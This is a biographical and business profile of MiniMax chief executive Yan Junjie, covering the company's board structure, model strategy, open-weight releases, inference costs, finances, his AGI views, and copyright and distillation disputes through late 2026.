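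Four of the board's nine members are executives: Yan, Yun, Zhou and Zhao Pengyu, who joined in August 2023 and leads research on language models. Chen Yingjie of Alibaba and Liu of miHoYo are non-executive directors. The three independent directors are Huang Guobin, a former J.P. Morgan banker; Wang Pengcheng, an accounting professor; and Zhu Huaxing, a physicist at Peking University. The executives are one short of a majority. However, investors' rights to appoint directors ended with the listing, so Chen and Liu now need the support of a shareholder vote to keep their seats, and Yan has the majority in that vote.

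Yan is both chairman and chief executive, which departs from Hong Kong's corporate governance code. Companies may do this if they explain why. MiniMax says combining the roles makes leadership consistent and decisions faster.

MiniMax's listing document says that controlling shareholders will not vote on transactions in which they have a material interest. This matters because Yan owns 99% of a separate Chinese firm that does business with MiniMax. That firm and its subsidiary hold the licenses for the group's apps and websites, because Chinese law limits foreign ownership of some internet services to 50% and MiniMax's parent is a Cayman company. MiniMax pays the two firms for support services, up to US$4.0 million in 2026, and says it could easily buy the same services elsewhere.

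Some of these rules applied at a shareholder meeting on September 15, 2026, according to MiniMax's *于2026年9月15日（星期二）举行的股东特别大会的投票表决结果* (2026). Alibaba had to abstain when shareholders approved new spending limits for the cloud and model-access agreements. Yan and the companies he controls could not vote for two other resolutions, one of which let the board issue new Class A shares. That resolution passed with 94.9% of the vote. Yun's Class B shares supplied 39% of all the votes cast on it, so the founders' side still had a large say without Yan. The resolution would have passed without Yun's votes, since 91.6% of the Class A votes were also in favor.

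### Arguments for and against the structure

MiniMax argues that the structure lets it benefit from the "continuing vision and leadership" of people who will run it for the long term. This argument has some merit for a company that lost US$251 million in 2025, even on its own adjusted measure, and whose goal may be many years away. A founder who can lose a vote after a bad year has reason to cut research that takes longer to produce results. Yan also owns more of MiniMax than anyone else, so he bears much of the financial loss from his own mistakes. Professional investors also accepted the arrangement. About three-quarters of the private money, US$1.17 billion, came in rounds after July 2023.

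Those investors had protections that people who buy the shares today lack, most importantly the right to have their shares bought back. The annual report warns that the interests of those with extra votes may differ from those of shareholders as a whole. Yan bears less than a quarter of any fall in the company's value but can decide most questions alone, and he would keep control even after much more dilution. The safeguards deal reasonably well with self-dealing and changes to the basic rules, but do little about an honest mistake in strategy. If Yan backs the wrong kind of model or spends too much on computing, other shareholders can object or sell but cannot replace him.

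## Chief executive: decisions and public positions, 2022 to 2026

In July 2026 Yan was still chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer, according to *MiniMax raises $2bn as its CEO forgoes pay until AGI* (Dina, 2026). In November, *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* (杨, 2026) called him chairman and chief executive, and December reports called him founder or chief executive. None of these later reports mentions a new chief technology officer, so he probably still holds all three posts and is responsible for both the models and the business.

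### Text, speech and video together

In its first year MiniMax trained language, image and audio models side by side, and it later added video and music. This was a demanding way to begin for a company with few chips. According to 字母榜's report on the November 2026 podcast interview, Yan did not know what form the models would eventually take, so he started in several directions and planned to merge them when the technology was ready. He also thinks that using several media gives a model more varied training data. In January he had told the Global Times that Chinese companies had less ground to make up in other media than in text, because OpenAI had worked on text since about 2018 but on other media only since about 2021 (*MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, 2026).

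The best result so far is in video. On December 6, Yan said that H3, MiniMax's open-weight video model, had passed 200 million downloads in four months, according to 第一财经's *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：下一代视频模型，是智能的视觉表达层* (2026). A month earlier, he had said it was downloaded about 25 million times in one recent month. Both figures can be right only if downloads were much higher in the other months or the two counts cover different things. Neither figure measures how many people use the model.

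Yan concedes that MiniMax would have moved faster at first with a single medium. The drawback of working on several became clear with M3, the language model it released on June 1, 2026. According to 第一财经's *闫俊杰谈MiniMax上市后表现* (2026), Yan blamed the model's disappointing reception on having only one department working on large models at the time. In the opinion column *MiniMax不是慕容复*, 佘宗明 (2026) instead blames the company's priorities, saying that MiniMax had put much of its effort into companion apps, speech and video while the industry was judging companies on reasoning and programming. The two explanations are close, since assigning only one department to the main model was itself a decision about priorities.

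Yan then reorganized MiniMax around that model. He said the whole company did nothing for five months but improve the model's intelligence, which is an exaggeration, because MiniMax also released H3 in about August and an image model in November. The main result was M4, released on December 3, with 2.74 trillion parameters compared with M3's 428 billion. It is almost certainly the model of about 2.7 trillion parameters, known internally as M3 Pro, that 每日经济新闻's *MiniMax创始人兼CEO闫俊杰发全员信* (2026) had said might appear as early as the third quarter.

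Yan is keeping to the original plan. MiniMax still has two lines, M for language and H for video, images and audio, and he wants to combine the best of each in one system. Until he does, the main argument for building everything at once remains unproven.

### Consumer apps

MiniMax's first app, Glow, let users chat with virtual companions. Yan describes it as an experiment to test the models and says its millions of users were a surprise. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye (星野) followed. According to the Global Times interview, Yan had set three principles on the first day: serve users directly, operate internationally and let technology lead. He also said the real product is the model itself.

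After ChatGPT's release, Yan decided that infrastructure, data and models all had to grow faster than he had planned. He also recalls that MiniMax had been the only Chinese company working on large language models until then, and that about 20 others soon joined. The claim that MiniMax was the only one cannot be right as stated, since Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu had already published such models.

The apps gave MiniMax most of its early income and a foreign market. Henan Daily's *让中国人工智能在全球赛道实现突围* (2026) puts the overseas share of 2025 revenue at 73%. Since then, businesses and programmers have overtaken consumers as a source of revenue. The 2026 figures in the table come from TMTPost, and those for 2025 are calculated from the growth rates.

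| Revenue (US$ million) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 21.2 | 42.6 | 100.9 |
| Platform and business services | 9.2 | 73.9 | 703.1 |
| Total | 30.4 | 116.6 | 283.1 |

Consumer revenue doubled, but the apps' share of the business fell from about 70% to 37% in a year because demand for the models themselves grew much faster.

### Open weights

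MiniMax's early models were available only through its own services, but in January 2025 the company published the weights of its MiniMax-01 models.

Yan argues that openness helps a company sell. Businesses and governments can run an open-weight model on their own machines, which keeps their data private, and can train it further. Outside developers also try things that MiniMax doesn't have the staff to try. Within two weeks of H3's release, they had built about 300 models on it. One, by the American company fal.ai, makes five seconds of video in three seconds, fast enough for a live stream that viewers can steer. Yan also sees openness as a way to compete with richer rivals such as ByteDance, which keeps its Seedance video model closed.

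It is harder to show that openness produced the revenue. The customers in the table pay to use MiniMax's services, whereas someone who downloads a model and runs it at home may pay nothing. Free weights probably advertise MiniMax, but they also let a company like fal.ai offer a faster version of its product.

MiniMax limits that risk. TMTPost reports that the H3 component that interprets complicated mixed inputs is available only as a hosted service. The H3 license also restricts where the model can be used, and anyone whose product built on H3 earns over US$20 million a year needs MiniMax's written permission. H3 is therefore less open than Yan's usual term, "open source", implies.

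In the podcast he promised to keep releasing models openly until MiniMax reaches AGI. That decision may not be his alone. On October 23 MiniMax announced that it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some recent and future models as technology exports with China's Ministry of Commerce.

### Competing on inference cost

Yan now says the company's name summarizes his strategy, with "Mini" standing for low inference cost (the cost of running a trained model to produce output) and "Max" for the highest possible intelligence. In January he had said that the name came from the game-theory algorithm and that he liked the tension in it, so the explanation about cost may have come later.

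His reason for the strategy is a shortage of chips. He told the podcast that computing power is always a constraint for a Chinese company. This was franker than what he had told the Global Times ten months earlier, though compatible with it. He had said then that he did not regard computing power as a bottleneck, because innovation could get around it.

Much of the saving comes from using only part of a model for each token (a word or piece of a word). M2 uses 10 billion of its 230 billion parameters, and M4 uses 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion, or 2.4%. Yan said that M2 matched leading models in programming at a tenth of their price.

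Large models also need a lot of memory. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In long tasks, these stored results, called the KV cache, fill the chip's fastest memory and limit how many requests it can handle at once. According to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), M4 needs about a quarter as much cache per token as the previous design. It also moves older data to ordinary solid-state drives, keeping the index and the most-used data in fast memory. Outside China, M4 costs US$0.80 per million input tokens and US$3.10 per million output tokens.

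MiniMax has also adapted M4 to run inference on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, but it did not train the model on Chinese chips. The adaptation therefore reduces the company's dependence on foreign hardware but does not end it.

Yan's more ambitious argument is that cheap inference makes models better. After the first pass over broad data comes post-training, in which a model attempts tasks over and over and learns from the results. Every attempt is a piece of inference, so

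number of attempts = computing budget ÷ cost of one attempt

MiniMax claims that M3.1 Flash, which it released in October, cut the cost of agent tasks (long jobs that a model carries out with tools) by 70%. If the cost of training attempts fell as much, the same budget would cover 3.3 times as many. Lawrence Burns of Scottish Mortgage, who interviewed Yan, compared this to a golfer who can practice more because he pays less for balls. Yan thinks MiniMax may one day have the largest post-training system. 东方财富网's *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026) reports that in December he called efficiency a precondition for reaching the frontier, not just a way to save money.

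The arithmetic is correct, but attempts are useful only if the tasks are well chosen and the grading is accurate. Competitors can make the same calculation, and TMTPost notes that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also cut its use of fast memory for the cache to a quarter and had a larger round of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training.

MiniMax used 20% as much computing power for M4's reinforcement learning as for its initial training. M4 came first among open models on several tests of software engineering and web development, and MiniMax (2026) calls it the most intelligent model it has trained. Yan said it was probably the best in China, although the company gave it only 50 points in its internal assessment. However, 佘宗明 reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat M4 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, scoring 68.2% to M4's 56.6%.

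### Revenue and losses

Yan told the podcast that AI companies will become profitable by lowering inference costs, without raising prices. MiniMax's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, rose from 12.2% in 2024 to 25.4% in 2025, but its losses grew. It had an adjusted loss of US$250.9 million on revenue of US$79.0 million in 2025, then lost more in the first half of 2026 alone, US$293 million on revenue of US$116.6 million. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from US$3.17 to US$2.51.

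More recent sales look much stronger. Yan said that revenue had reached an annual rate of over US$800 million by August, with over 80% from businesses. That rate is August's revenue multiplied by 12, which implies about US$67 million for the month, more than half of MiniMax's revenue from January to June. However, one month is limited evidence that sales will stay at that level, and Yan gave no date for reaching profit.

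Yan wants to use the savings from cheap inference to keep prices low, pay for more post-training and eventually make a profit. Each dollar saved can go to only one of these, so his plan depends on sales growing faster than research spending.

### The letter of July 2026

MiniMax's shares reached HK$1,330 on March 18, 2026, about eight times the offer price. On July 9, many early shareholders could sell for the first time. 金融界's *MiniMax完成160亿港币融资，CEO宣布AGI实现前零薪酬* (2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, puts the number of shares released at 153 million, or 48.9% of the company. Over 80% of the pre-listing and cornerstone investors had said they would keep their shares, according to 每日经济新闻, but the price fell 18% that day to HK$297.40.

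The next day MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (about US$2 billion) by selling new shares and convertible bonds. It plans to spend 80% of the net proceeds on AI infrastructure and on developing models. Yan wrote to his staff the same day that he would take no salary until "the day we achieve AGI". He said that over four years he would also give shares equal to 4% of the company to long-serving staff and another 1% to a fund for open-source developers.

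The salary is worth far less than the gift of shares. 金融界, citing the annual report, gives his total pay for 2025 as US$241,000, about 0.1% of that year's adjusted loss. At the July 9 price, 5% of MiniMax was worth about HK$4.7 billion, or US$600 million, roughly 2,500 times that pay. The gift is 5% of the whole company and more than a fifth of what he owns, not 5% of his shares, as Dina describes it. If he carries it out, he will make a large personal sacrifice and spare other shareholders the dilution that issuing new shares to staff would cause.

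The published terms do not include a test for AGI or name anyone to judge whether it has been achieved. Yan's own standard, which he gave in November, requires AI to be able to develop new theories and to be the main source of scientific breakthroughs. This is stricter than the description in MiniMax's annual report. It also concerns AI in general, while the letter refers to what "we" achieve. In practice, Yan would decide whether AGI had been achieved. Hong Kong's listing rules give a committee with a majority of independent directors a role in setting executives' pay, but not in defining AGI.

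The salary at stake is so small that Yan has little reason to declare AGI early. His promise on open models also ends when AGI arrives, and it matters more because, if he decides when that happens, he also decides when he may stop publishing weights.

The letter did not stop the decline. 观察者网's *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (2026) puts the share price at HK$156 in early November, and 佘宗明 puts it at HK$87 in early December, a little over half the offer price of HK$165. After M4's release, the shares rose by as much as 48% on December 4, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). A 48% rise from HK$87 would still leave them well below the offer price.

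### Views on AGI and the pace of progress

Yan's public standing rose quickly after the listing. On January 19, 2026, he spoke at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's annual work report and the next five-year plan. According to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*, he was the second founder of an AI model company to attend such a meeting, after Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. The other speakers included the head of the State Grid, the president of Peking University and a badminton player. The official summary combines all the speakers' remarks, so it is evidence of Yan's standing but not that he influenced policy.

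The Global Times interview appeared the following week. In it, Yan said that part of the industry expects revolutionary development in 2027, though one of the headings presents this as fact. He himself predicted that the next breakthrough would be an AI researcher, a system that explores and learns by itself and helps build better AI. In May he said only that progress over the next three years might be as fast as over the last three.

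Yan told Burns in December 2025 that the best Chinese models had about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. In the podcast he gave no new percentage, but said that both sides had improved at about the same speed for three years and that the last 5% might be harder than the first 95%.

These percentages have no clear unit. 观察者网 cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the gap at 2.7% because the best American model scored 1,503 on the Arena ranking in March and the best Chinese one 1,464. Arena scores come from people choosing between two answers, and their zero point is arbitrary, so dividing one by the other means little. The difference of 39 points is more informative:

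chance that people prefer the American answer = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

The models were close by that measure. But preferences in short comparisons may be weak evidence of performance on long and difficult tasks, where Yan expects the remaining gap to be hard to close.

He also believes that AGI is too important to belong to any one company, country or organization, and that the people who use and improve the models should share in it. This is why MiniMax's slogan is "Intelligence with everyone" and not "for everyone". Publishing model weights is a step in that direction, but MiniMax, which Yan controls, decides what to publish and on what terms.

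### Safety

Yan has said little in public about the dangers of AI. The long accounts in 字母榜, TMTPost and 观察者网 of his podcast interview cover cost, competition and openness, but contain nothing from him about misuse, loss of control or fear of models surpassing people. When Burns asked what the world would look like if MiniMax succeeded, Yan said he thought more intelligence would change how people understand the universe.

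Two of Yan's aims raise safety questions. He wants agents that set their own goals and check their own results over long tasks, which would give people fewer chances to notice mistakes. He also plans to publish model weights all the way to AGI, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Defenders of open models usually reply that openness lets outside researchers find faults and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. Yan makes the second argument, but in these interviews he does not explain what he would do if a finished model proved too dangerous to release.

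### Legal and commercial disputes

In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax for copyright infringement in a federal court in California. They alleged that its video service, Hailuo AI, produced their characters on request, and objected to MiniMax advertising the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". MiniMax did not immediately comment. Yan is not a defendant.

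In February 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, alleged that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, most of the total for the three companies. MiniMax did not immediately comment on this either. Anthropic can see its own account records, but it is also a competitor, and outsiders cannot easily check its claim. If the claim is right, some of the efficiency that Yan credits to engineering came from another company's spending.

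Both disputes concern the company's conduct. As chief executive and technology chief, Yan is responsible for its policy on training data, but his role does not show that he ordered or knew about what the studios and Anthropic allege.
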